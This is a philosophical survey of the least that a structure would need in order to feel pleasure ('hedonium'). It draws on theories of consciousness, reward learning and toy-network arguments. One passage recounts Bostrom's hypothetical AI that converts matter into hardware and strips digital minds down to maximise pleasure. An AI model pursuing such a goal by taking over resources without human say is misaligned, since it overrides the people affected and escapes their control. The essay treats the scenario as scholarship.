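# Minimal physical and computational requirements for positively valenced experience

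## The question and the terms it needs

Hedonium is hypothetical matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources it uses. The idea belongs to ethics and to speculation about the far future. Some philosophers hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and many think that a mind could run on a machine as well as on a brain. If both claims are true, someone could increase the amount of good in the world without creating whole happy people. An engineer could take one happy mind, remove every faculty its happiness does not depend on, and copy what remains using as few resources as the hardware allows. Each copy would feel pleasure without being able to see, plan, speak or remember. A structure like this, built only to be in a pleasant state, is called a pleasure generator here.

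What is the least that a pleasure generator would have to contain? The answer would also help us understand what pleasure is and which creatures have it, so the question could interest even someone who finds the idea of such a generator repellent.

### Where the word comes from

According to the EA Forum entry *Hedonium*, the word "hedonium" dates from Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman asked what hedonistic utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of pleasure minus pain, should expect if civilisation spread across the galaxy. He observed that animal life produces pleasure and pain at a very low density. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and he argued that very efficient computers could emulate animal nervous systems with much less energy than the animals need. Programmers could then streamline the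 software until it had only the features that matter for pleasure. Shulman used "hedonium" for computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its counterpart for pain.

The idea already had another name, orgasmium. In a January 2011 exchange on LessWrong, a forum with its own wiki, editors distinguished orgasmium from "utilitronium", which is matter optimised for whatever its maker values and need not feel anything.

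In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI with pleasure as its only final goal. The EA Forum entry traces the passage to his book *Superintelligence*. The AI turns matter into computing hardware, runs digital minds in a state of euphoria, and then strips them down to save computation. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and drop memory, perception, language and executive function (the planning and control of action). It might simulate that circuitry coarsely, without the lower-level processes in the neurons, or replace frequent computations with a lookup table, a stored list of ready-made results. It might also let many minds share most of their machinery.

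Bostrom added the condition that the AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. Nearly all the difficulty comes from this condition. Shulman acknowledged that pleasure may involve access to conscious reflection and connections to decision-making and memory. If it does, an AI that removes memory and executive function also removes the pleasure, and it continues to fill space with systems that feel nothing.

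Writers do not quite agree on what hedonium maximises. Shulman counted pleasure per unit of energy, while *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) counts it per kilogram per second, and a structure that did well on one measure might do badly on the other. LessWrong currently defines hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in constant supreme bliss, so mildly contented matter would not qualify. But a hedonistic utilitarian would want the greatest sum of pleasure, as Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman. Many mild pleasures might add up to more than a few intense ones.

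Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure is. We can't say whether fear or pride is the more energy-efficient emotion, for example, because no one knows what would count as one unit of either. One standard proposal for the unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. This is imprecise even for people, and it is unclear what optimised hardware would have to do to produce one. I think the objection is a good one against any claim about pleasure per joule. It is much weaker against the question of what is the simplest structure that feels anything pleasant, because answering that only requires distinguishing some pleasure from none.

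### Three questions in one

Would the structure be conscious at all? If so, would its experience be pleasant? And could anyone tell?

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Tasting coffee is phenomenally conscious, but as far as anyone knows, regulating blood pressure is not. "Consciousness" and "experience" can refer to the same thing. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, uses "positive valence" for the particular way that pleasure feels, namely good. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. That dimension presumably has a middle. Staring at a blank grey wall, for example, is an experience that may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Knowing how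 to build a conscious machine would therefore not be enough to know how to build one that feels pleasure.

Pleasure in the ordinary sense is an experience, so unfelt pleasure is a contradiction. But scientists can measure the bodily and neural reactions that usually accompany pleasure without asking anyone how they feel. They call such a reaction to a reward "liking", in quotation marks, whether or not the subject feels pleasure. Without the quotation marks, liking means felt pleasure. A newborn who licks its lips at a drop of sugar water shows "liking". "Wanting", also in quotation marks, is the motivational pull of a reward. A gambler who can't leave the machine but no longer enjoys it has plenty of "wanting" and little liking. Some experiments suggest that a person can show "liking" while feeling no pleasure. If so, the reward circuitry that Bostrom's AI keeps might work perfectly and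 produce "liking" without any felt pleasure.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes an experience pleasant, and their answers imply different minimal requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) notes that a person may enjoy the same taste less, or not at all, on another occasion while its sensory quality and intensity stay much the same. Pleasantness therefore seems to be something other than one more sensation. On phenomenal theories, it is still a matter of how the experience feels. On attitudinal theories, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, a sensation is pleasant because its subject is pleased to be having it, much as one might be pleased that a shop is open. If an attitudinal theory is right, a system needs both a sensation and the capacity to take an attitude toward it. A phenomenal theory may require less. *Pleasure* describes the "experiential core"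 of the traditional picture as the view that pleasure is a momentary experience that needs nothing much more extended in order to exist. Proponents of hedonium need something close to this view to be true.

It would be hard to tell whether a pleasure generator feels anything, because people usually learn about each other's pleasures by asking or watching, and a pleasure generator neither talks nor acts. An engineer could add a speech module, but then the system would no longer be minimal, and its reports might reflect the module's design more than any feeling. Researchers who study animals look for markers, meaning behaviours or abilities that count as evidence of consciousness, but they disagree about what to conclude when markers are missing. *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes the "symmetry view", on which good evidence that an organism lacks enough of the relevant markers justifies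 concluding that it is not conscious, and a rival view, on which nobody can say either way. A pleasure generator would lack behavioural markers by design, so researchers who held the symmetry view would conclude that it is not conscious before anyone had looked inside, while those who held the rival view would leave the question open indefinitely.

### Role, substrate and the main theories

A state's functional role is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. For example, tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes withdrawal, complaint and later caution. One of the more specific proposals about pleasure, which *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) takes from work by Butlin and by Dickinson and Balleine, is that pleasure and displeasure are the interface between motivation and cognition. An agent that selects actions to achieve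 goals must represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two to calculate each action's expected reward. On this proposal, pleasure makes the values available to the calculation.

The substrate is the physical material and organisation that realise a state. Neurons are one substrate, and a silicon chip that filled the same functional role would be another. Does filling the role suffice for feeling, or does the substrate matter too? The leading theories of consciousness part company over this, and over which role it would be:

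- Global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store that sends it to many specialised systems at once, such as memory, planning and speech.
- Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when its subject represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state.
- Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a property called integrated information, or phi, which measures how far a system's causal powers over itself exceed those of its parts.
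- Illusionists accept that people have pains and pleasures but deny that these have the private, indescribable inner qualities that people attribute to them, and one proposal to start building hedonium rests on exactly that assumption.
- Biological views tie consciousness to living bodies, for instance to metabolism or the regulation of an organism's internal state, so that the right computation alone would not be enough.

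### What suffices and what any subject needs

A condition is sufficient for pleasure if everything that meets it feels pleasure. It is necessary if everything that feels pleasure meets it. The simplest pleasure generator would meet a sufficient condition, and removing any part of it would stop the pleasure. There might be several very different designs like this, in which case a part found in only one of them would not be necessary for pleasure in general.

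Evidence from human brains does not support claims of necessity and sufficiency equally well. If damage to a region always abolishes a certain kind of experience, the human brain needs that region for that experience, but another system might not, just as a diesel engine runs without the spark plugs that a petrol engine needs. If people report the experience whenever the region settles into a certain pattern of activity, that is decent evidence that the pattern suffices in humans. But those people also had a brainstem keeping them awake and a memory retaining what had happened. The evidence leaves open whether the pattern would suffice in a dish, with everything else gone, which is the question that matters for a pleasure generator.

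Research on consciousness has leaned towards the human case from the start. Aeon's *Are we ready to study consciousness in crabs and the like?* describes how a manifesto by Francis Crick and Christof Koch directed the field towards vision in mammals, on the ground that research must begin with human consciousness, the kind we know. Theories that grew out of this work often set no minimum for consciousness. *The facilitation hypothesis* (2020), a blog commentary on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, gives the example of the workspace, where it is unclear which specialised systems must receive its contents, and how many. A human brain has dozens of candidates, so human data do little to settle this, but someone designing the smallest possible workspace needs to know the number.

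Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes a "theory-heavy" approach, which uses one chosen theory to determine which creatures are conscious, and a "theory-neutral" approach, which relies on the data alone. Closer To Truth's *Birch's Comparative Sentience* summarises his objections that the first inherits any flaws in the chosen theory and the second cannot establish what the data are evidence for. Birch's own "theory-light" approach, which lies between the two, assumes only that conscious perception helps an animal do certain things that unconscious perception helps with less or not at all. This is a sensible way to study bees, but it is of little use for studying a structure that performs no tasks.

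### The kinds of evidence

No single method settles all three questions, and the available ones differ in what they could show even if they worked perfectly.

- Analysis of what pleasure does can rule designs out. If being pleased partly consists in being disposed to prolong or seek something, then a thing with no such dispositions is not pleased, whatever it is made of.
- Toy networks, a handful of units wired to meet the stated conditions of a theory, show how little the theory literally asks for. A reader may conclude that consciousness is cheap or that the theory left something out, and the network does not decide between them.
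- The requirements of the leading theories give a parts list, good only if the theory is true.
- Cases in which a recording, a simulation or non-living material reproduces brain activity hold the pattern fixed and change what produces it. They are mostly thought experiments, and they test how far a theory's supporters will follow it.
- Experiments on people who can report, comparing what the brain does when they see a stimulus with what it does when they miss it, are the best evidence about what suffices in humans. Related experiments on timing bear on how briefly an experience could last.
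- Stimulation and damage of pleasure circuits, mostly in rats, can show how small a piece of tissue is able to raise or lower a "liking" reaction. Whether the animal feels the difference takes a further argument.
- Animals and children without a cerebral cortex test claims of necessity directly. One clear case of joy without a cortex would refute the claim that joy needs one, although "clear" is hard to achieve with a child who cannot speak.
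- The behaviour of insects and other animals with small nervous systems could bring down the estimate of how many neurons are enough, to the extent that the behaviour is good evidence of feeling.
- Proposed tests for engineered structures address the last question, whether anyone could tell, and each has to assume some link between feeling and what an outsider can measure.

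## Can a thing that does nothing feel pleasure?

A pleasure generator has nothing to pursue, avoid or decide, although pleasure helps animals do all three. Whether it could still feel pleasure depends on what pleasure does and on how strictly a state has to do that to count as pleasure.

### What pleasure does in animals

Pleasure keeps an animal at what it is doing. A rat keeps drinking sugar water, and a child enjoying a game doesn't come when her father calls her to dinner. Aristotle noticed that pleasure strengthens an activity against competing ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure. Pleasure also holds attention. James Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that having a pleasant sensation and attending to it were the same thing. Gilbert Ryle, who denied that pleasure is ever an episode of experience, still explained enjoyment as doing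 something attentively and with no inclination to do otherwise.

Pleasure also helps animals learn, since they tend to repeat what turned out well. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Wanting" dominates while an animal looks for food and "liking" while it eats, but learning goes on throughout.

Finally, pleasure lets an animal compare things that have little in common. An animal that is both cold and hungry can't always eat and shelter at once, so it needs a way to weigh food against warmth. Berridge and Kringelbach review imaging studies in which food, sex, drugs, music and the sight of loved ones activate overlapping regions of the human brain, and they take the overlap as a sign of a "common currency". They acknowledge that scanners are too coarse to rule out separate groups of neurons for each reward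 within those regions.

A pleasure generator could do almost none of this. It has no activity to sustain and no later chance to use anything it learns. It has only one content, so attention has nothing to select among, and it has no options to compare. The closest it could come is a loop that maintains its own state, much as a latch in a computer chip holds a 1 until something resets it. Few people would say that this alone makes the latch feel pleasure.

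It is also unclear how much of what pleasure does depends on its being felt. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that hedonic circuits containing millions of neurons would not have evolved unless they brought some benefit. But they attribute that benefit to the measurable reactions, which they think appeared first, with feeling following later in some species. Even in people, an unfelt "liking" reaction to a very brief or mild stimulus can change what the person does next. A state can therefore do much of what pleasure does without being felt, which is a reason to doubt that doing these things is sufficient for pleasure, though it might still be necessary.

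### Exercise, disposition and kind

Suppose pleasure requires the right functional role. A state might "have" a role in three senses, and whether a pleasure generator meets the requirement depends on which sense is meant.

The exercise reading requires the state to be steering, teaching or holding attention right now, which is too strict. If a falling branch instantly kills a woman while she is enjoying an ice cream, her last half-second of pleasure teaches her nothing and alters no choice, but she surely still enjoys it. A defender could point to what her brain was doing within that half-second, such as attending to the taste. That reply works for her but not for a generator, which has no attention to direct.

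On the disposition reading, the state must be one that would do these things given the chance. Philosophers commonly treat desire this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone can want a mango while asleep or drugged, because she would get one if nothing prevented her. A bare pleasure generator fails on this reading too. It contains nothing that chooses, so its state would not influence a choice even given the chance.

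An engineer could add a small decision-making system, connect it to the pleasant state and leave it idle. The disposition would then exist, but if someone cut the wire to the idle system, the pleasure would end even though nothing going on in the machine had changed. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to think that pleasure depends only on what is happening in a system, not on what would happen if things were different.

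The kind reading comes from David Lewis, who argued for it in his 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". Lewis imagined a madman whose pain has the wrong causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He makes no effort to stop it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who behaves in pain just as people do, but whose pain is the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis thought a good theory should allow both of them to be in pain. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that each of the obvious theories excludes one of them. Functionalism, the view that to be in pain is to be in a state that fills the pain role, excludes the madman. The identity theory, the view that pain is a certain type of neural activity, excludes the Martian.

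Lewis's solution was that pain, for a given creature, is whatever state typically fills the pain role in its population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays that role in other human beings. Lewis (1983) repeats in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the madman can be in pain even if his own state lacks the right causes and effects.

Lewis's account would allow for mad pleasure, a state that sustains nothing and teaches nothing but is still pleasure because it is the right state in the right kind of creature. A pleasure generator could have such a state only if it belonged to a suitable population. Lewis preferred a population that the creature belongs to, in which it is not exceptional, and which forms a natural kind such as a species. Suppose someone stripped a human mind down to its reward circuitry. The circuitry's state would be of a type that plays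 the pleasure role in humans, but it is doubtful that what remained would be a human being, and if it were, it would be a very exceptional one. A generator designed from scratch would have an even weaker claim to pleasure, since Lewis concluded that a being that was mad, alien and unique all at once could not be in pain. Making a billion copies of the generator wouldn't help, because the state would play no role in any of them.

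Another problem for the kind reading is that, on Lewis's view of pain, how the madman feels would depend on other people's nervous systems. Suppose a disease rewired every human except the madman, so that his current state played the role of hunger in everyone else. On the kind reading, his pain might then become hunger without any change in him. Lewis couldn't reply that the population settles only which word applies. On the last page of the original paper, which is printed with his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983), he insists that having pain and feeling pain are the same, so a theory of which states are pains is also a theory of how they feel.

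A variant avoids this by appealing to history. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau treat desires as states whose biological function is to produce action, whether or not they dispose a particular creature to act. If the same goes for pleasure, the madman's state keeps its function even when everyone around him changes. But then a generator copied from a human brain could feel pleasure while a physically identical one, built by an engineer who had never seen a brain, did not. This variant makes feeling depend on ancestry, which an engineer could no more build into the machine than the neighbours that the kind reading requires.

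### The Weather Watchers and people who cannot move

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the best-known example of creatures that feel without acting. They are intelligent, rooted to the surface of their planet, and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and hopes, and a sunny morning can please them, but they lack the physiology to behave in any way or even to be disposed to behave. Strawson holds that they still want the things that would please them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, he thinks some actual people may be in a similar position after neurological injuries that removed their dispositions to act.

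If the Weather Watchers are possible, pleasure does not require action, or even a readiness to act. It is much less clear that they support the case for the pleasure generator. A Weather Watcher who enjoys the sunshine may also attend to it, remember it, compare it with yesterday's drizzle and hope for more. Its pleasure then has many effects, all inside the creature, and a functionalist can accept Weather Watchers by counting these effects as part of pleasure's role. The kind reading can accept them without appealing to another species, since the state plays this inner role in every Weather Watcher.

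Suppose these abilities are removed one at a time. Without memory, the Weather Watcher can no longer compare the sunshine with yesterday's rain, and without expectation it can no longer hope. If attention and thought go as well, only a pleasure generator remains, and most people are much less confident that it feels pleasure than they were in the original case. The story doesn't establish whether the pleasure stopped or, if it did, at what point.

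Strawson puts little weight on roles. In *Mental Reality*, he defines a mental being as one that has experience or is currently capable of having it, and he remarks that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". He also describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts discs from squares without any experience. So an ability doesn't require experience, and a creature could have experience that contributes nothing to its abilities. This view is coherent, but it gives an engineer no way to tell which inactive things have experience.

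Paralysed people provide stronger evidence. A person with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, is awake and can think but can move little more than the eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. In it he describes how he enjoyed remembering and imagining meals. He would almost certainly still have felt this pleasure if he had lost control of the eyelid as well.

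Such a person has lost motor output, but the pleasant state still reaches the systems for memory, attention and planning, which still use it. If surgeons could restore the connection to the muscles, the effects would show at once. A pleasure generator has no other systems to receive or use its state, so there is no connection to restore. Theories that explain consciousness by broadcasting face the same problem when nothing receives the broadcast.

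An intermediate case is a person whose brain damage has destroyed the systems that used the pleasant state. On the disposition reading, neither this person nor the generator can feel pleasure, since the state would not lead to anything in either. On the kind reading, the person can feel pleasure, as an unusual human being, but the generator cannot. A clear report of pleasure would settle the question, but a person who could give one would still have a system that used the state to produce the report.

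### How little three theories would accept

Philosophers have mostly had animals in mind when trying to explain what makes an experience pleasant, but their theories can be read as instructions for building something that feels pleasure.

Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argued in 2019 that a pleasant experience is a command about itself, "More of me!", and an unpleasant one is the command "Less of me!". This is a form of imperativism, the view that a state's pleasantness lies in what it commands its subject to do. The theory requires at least a conscious state and something that can obey the command by prolonging or strengthening that state. A self-sustaining loop might meet the second requirement, if a state's tendency to bring about more of itself were enough to make it the command "More of me!". But the theory explains what makes an already conscious experience pleasant, so a loop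 that nothing else had made conscious would still feel nothing.

Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, raises a difficulty for the related view that pleasures are experiences one wants to continue. People often take pleasure in finishing a tedious job but rarely want to continue it or start another. Barlassina and Hayward can answer that the relief calls for more relief, not more of the job. Carruthers also thinks that pleasure comes before desire, because people desire an outcome by imagining it and responding with some degree of pleasure. If he is right, the generator would not need desires to feel pleasure.

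Carruthers himself holds a form of evaluativism, on which pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the animal, as a matter of degree. The representation can be wrong, as when an addictive drug feels wonderful. Because it carries information about value, it can guide decisions and learning. On this view the minimal structure is an internal gauge that normally tracks how well things are going, together with systems that use its readings. But nothing is good or bad for a generator in the relevant sense, and its gauge would stay at maximum whatever happened. A fuel gauge stuck on full still represents a full tank, falsely, but only because such gauges normally measure fuel. Carruthers also allows for unconscious pleasure, such as the signals that deep brain structures receive from the gut when sugar and fat arrive, so even a working gauge would leave open whether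 the generator feels anything.

Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward learning, in which the brain strengthens whatever led to a reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire, this theory implies that something could have desires even if it could neither move nor feel. In Schroeder's view, pleasure is an effect of the reward system and represents a net increase in how far the creature's desires are satisfied. A small learning device could therefore have desires, but it would need a further component to represent this increase before it could be pleased. A generator that stayed in one perfect state would never have such an increase, so its pleasure would have to constantly misrepresent its desires as becoming better satisfied.

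### A generator that learns to expect its reward

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to work this problem out in numbers. In this branch of computer science, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ask when such an agent is happy, and they deliberately set aside whether it is conscious. Their answer is that the agent is happy when things go better than it expected:

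happiness = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its earlier estimate of the total future reward, and V′ is its estimate after the latest step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Computer scientists call the result the prediction error, and many learning programs use it to correct V. Daswani and Leike imagine Mary, an airline passenger who receives a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of future reward falls by much more, so she is unhappy.

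If a pleasure generator receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of its future is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If its estimate V starts at 0, the first prediction error is 1. Because the situation never changes, V′ and V are nearly the same once learning is under way, so the error is about 1 + 0.9V − V, or 1 − 0.1V. The error is 0.5 when V reaches 5 and 0 when V reaches 10. If the generator raises its estimate by a tenth of the error at each step, the error falls to about 0.37 after a hundred steps and to less than 0.01 after five hundred. On this definition, the generator has then stopped being happy, even though its reward hasn't changed.

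Making the rewards random would not keep the generator's happiness above zero on average. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent which knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero, because the lucky and unlucky steps cancel out. They do find one way to keep the number positive, which is to freeze the agent's estimate at a pessimistic level. If V stays at 5 in the example, the error stays at 0.5 forever. They object that such an agent would take no sensible actions, but this objection does not apply to a machine that takes no actions at all. However, the generator's error can stay positive only if it is not used for learning, because learning would make the happiness fade.

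The natural reply is that pleasure depends on the level of reward and has little to do with surprise. A hungry person still enjoys the tenth mouthful of soup, though it is no surprise, and "liking" reactions to a taste rise and fall with appetite. Rats still show normal "liking" after researchers destroy their mesolimbic dopamine pathways, although dopamine is the brain chemical most strongly linked to prediction errors. Daswani and Leike would not disagree, since they equate pleasure with reward and use "happiness" only for the prediction error. In their terms, the steady generator has constant pleasure but no happiness.

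Human data don't yet show whether happiness depends on surprise or on the level of reward. Daswani and Leike tested their surprise-based definition on data from a smartphone game with 18,420 players, who chose between sure amounts and gambles and reported every few rounds how happy they were. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. The expected reward in this game was close to zero, so a good result was nearly always a surprise, and Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. Computer scientists who model emotion have not settled on one quantity either. The 2017 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* lists definitions based on learned value, prediction error, average reward and change in reward. Once the steady generator has learned, these definitions give 10,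 0, 1 and 0, respectively.

The reply also brings back the difficulty that led Daswani and Leike to reject reward level as a definition of happiness. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which actions are best. If one generator receives 1 at every step and another receives −1, and neither can change this, they face the same problem and both settle at a prediction error of zero. The reply implies that the first is in bliss and the second in misery, although they differ only in the sign of a number that an engineer chose.

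The sign of the reward would matter if each agent could switch itself off and receive 0 from then on. The agent with a reward of 1 would do best to stay on, and the agent with −1 would do best to switch off. Adding 2 to the reward for staying on, but not to the reward for being off, would now reverse the second agent's best choice. On the disposition reading, the contented agent would never have to use the switch, as long as it would do so if its reward fell below zero. This disposition requires little more than a comparison and a relay, and it gives the state a direction without giving any reason to think that the agent feels it.

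## Tiny networks that satisfy whole theories of consciousness

Some theories of consciousness require little more than the kind of feedback found in a computer chip's latch, which holds its state because each of its two logic gates feeds its output into the other. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claimed that for each model they considered, a very small neural network has the features that the model links to consciousness, yet isn't conscious.

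### Networks of two to nine neurons

Their simplest target is recurrence, in which signals flow back to the neurons they came from. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, Victor Lamme ties conscious vision to recurrent processing in the visual cortex. Two neurons that excite each other already form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient, the pair is conscious. If consciousness consisted of neurons firing in synchrony, three interconnected neurons would be enough to produce it.

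Adaptive resonance theory requires more structure. In this theory, neurons that respond to features of an object excite neurons that represent categories, and these send back an expectation of what the features should be. If the match is good enough, the two groups reinforce each other and settle into a stable pattern, called a resonance (Grossberg, 2020, *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*). Herzog and colleagues count up to seven neurons: three input neurons, three category neurons that compete until one wins, and perhaps one more to set how close the match must be.

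Other theories tie perception to a closed loop between sensing and acting. A thermostat has such a loop. Its sensor measures the temperature, its switch turns the heater on or off, and the heater changes what the sensor measures next. Two neurons could replace the sensor and the switch.

Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998 that a conscious network must be complex. It has to contain a cluster of neurons that is only loosely connected to the rest and has many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues meet this condition with nine neurons in three groups of three. They make the links between the groups very weak, so that each group is a distinct cluster. To give the groups many states, they describe each neuron's activity with p binary digits, which allows 2^p states. The neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the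 next 50, and on the last in 200/2^p. The total time is

100 + 50 + 25 + ... + 200/2^p = 200(1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds,

which is less than 200 however large p is. With ten digits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states, and a group agrees on one of them in 199.8 milliseconds.

This construction is less convincing than the others. The vote on the tenth digit takes a fifth of a millisecond, less time than a real neuron takes to fire once. A cell with 1,024 distinguishable states also does work that a brain would probably spread over many cells. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of simplicity. An engineer making hedonium would also need resources for whatever went on inside each unit.

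### Attention, cognition and size

These networks could stay tiny even if consciousness also required attention, which is one suggestion for what they lack. For example, a driver can follow a familiar road on autopilot and become conscious of a traffic sign only when she has to plan her route. A modeller can add attention with one extra input from a second group of neurons, and that group can be tiny as well.

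Cognitive ability doesn't distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones either. A pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without being conscious. People also do some of their thinking unconsciously. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) cite evidence that expert chess players can analyse a position without being conscious of it.

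Herzog and colleagues see no obvious reason why a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, should be conscious if a line of three is not. Doerig and colleagues add that if millions of neurons all do the same thing, the whole network behaves like a single neuron. The pattern of connections matters more than the number of cells, but three neurons with the right connections can produce steady states, oscillations and chaos.

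Even if consciousness requires all these ingredients together, a network that combines them would probably need no more than a few dozen cells, because each ingredient needs just a handful. Herzog and colleagues think that recurrence, attention and complexity may all be necessary for consciousness, but that something else has to be added before they are sufficient.

### The trivial realisation argument

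The philosopher Henry Shevlin makes the argument more general. Shevlin, in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, addresses theories that identify consciousness with some form of information processing. In outline, he argues:

1. According to theory T, any system with mechanism M has conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that has M.
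3. S is not conscious.

It follows that M is not sufficient for consciousness and that T is false.

Shevlin thinks premise 2 probably holds for most of the leading theories, because they identify consciousness with a process that a system could carry out without drives, a body or general intelligence. He doesn't prove it for every theory.

People who accept that the simple system is conscious reject premise 3. Those who think its builder left out part of the real mechanism reject premise 2. A theorist who meant only to explain human brains can reject premise 1, although Shevlin describes this as accepting the conclusion, since it leaves only a reduced form of the theory. Someone who is sceptical about intuitions can decline to accept premise 3 without claiming it is false.

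### Accepting that tiny systems are conscious

Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as willing to grant small networks an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. Tononi made a similar concession about integrated information theory when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a simple array of logic gates with an arbitrarily high phi. Albantakis (2025) defends this kind of answer in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. Any theory that states what is sufficient for consciousness implies a simplest system that qualifies. She argues that it is unscientific to add a minimum size or a biological requirement just to avoid an uncomfortable result, if the addition explains nothing else.

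She is right that such a theory must have a simplest case, but that case need not be tiny. The smallest aircraft that can carry a passenger across an ocean is still a large machine. If consciousness requires the ability to reason about many subjects, the simplest conscious system might contain millions of neurons.

Shevlin sees two problems with accepting that tiny systems are conscious. First, many people would feel bound to give a conscious robot some moral status, but would not feel this about a robot that merely had memory or attention. A supporter of hedonium would welcome that result. Second, many philosophers expect a theory of consciousness to organise what people already believe about which things are conscious, and a theory on which simple robots are conscious conflicts with those beliefs.

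A more serious problem for hedonium is how to count subjects. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two separate networks of three neurons, each conscious on its own. The two might merge, stay separate, or give rise to further subjects made up of neurons from both. Doerig and colleagues raise the same problem for whole brains and call it the large network argument. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain with more than ten billion may contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory must explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness. An engineer who packed pleasure generators close together would also need this explanation, because a single stray connection might change the number of subjects.

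### Adding the missing condition

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, call this problem the "small model objection". They defend a version of global workspace theory and admit that a network of about five neurons comes close to satisfying it. They first reply that most theories that define consciousness by function face the same objection. It comes up so often because scientists prefer simple theories, and a simple system can usually meet a simple set of conditions. That doesn't make the tiny networks any more likely to be conscious, since leaving something out can also make a theory simple.

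Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the idea that some further condition, which they call X, is missing. They want X to be plausible and supported by the science of consciousness, so that nobody can end the discussion by appealing to an unnamed X. Their candidates include the capacity to represent, to think or to act as an agent, and having a point of view, which they explain as distinguishing changes one has caused from those one has not. They argue that language agents, programs that use a large language model to form plans and act on them, have or could easily acquire all of these. A network of five neurons plausibly lacks at least thought, agency and a point of view, so these conditions would answer the small model objection.

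Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau give a similar answer for higher-order theories in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. They say that the required higher-order state must involve concepts or, on Lau's version of the theory, that the system must distinguish real perception from imagination and noise and send the result to a general reasoning system. They doubt that a few neurons could do either. They regard these conditions as already part of the theory, so they are rejecting premise 2.

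Grossberg's extra condition has more direct support from brain research. He holds that all conscious states are resonant but that some resonant states are not conscious, such as those that help the brain learn its way around a place or select actions. Those circuits lack neurons that respond to the outside world, as in vision, or to the body's internal senses, as in emotion. However, an engineer could connect the seven-neuron network to a light sensor, and it would still be tiny. Grossberg calls the distinction between small and large models unhelpful, because in his theory conscious vision comes only after several stages of processing have filled in what the eye misses, such as the part of the scene that falls on the blind spot. The brain needs these stages to act safely on what it sees. A pleasure generator never acts, so it is unclear whether his theory would require anything similar.

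Doerig and colleagues argue that adding conditions creates a dilemma. If a theorist defines "thought" precisely, say as any two-stage computation, someone can build a small system that satisfies the definition. If the word keeps its everyday meaning, nobody can tell which systems other than people have thoughts. They also point out that the added condition might explain more about consciousness than the original theory does. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig object to a newer theory that links consciousness to several functions, including reality monitoring. They argue that a system could carry out these functions without being conscious.

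The dilemma doesn't cover every case, because a precise condition can still be hard to meet. For example, "can play any board game after reading the rules" is fairly precise, and no five-neuron network meets it. Doerig and colleagues can still fairly demand a reason to think that consciousness depends on such a condition and doesn't merely accompany it in people.

Shevlin suggests judging whole systems by broad abilities such as general intelligence, without looking for one special mechanism. This would exclude simple robots and every pleasure generator. But the exclusion would result from the choice of criteria, since Shevlin proposes building existing beliefs about consciousness into the test. An engineer could not learn from it which missing ability had prevented the pleasure.

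### Theories about human brains only

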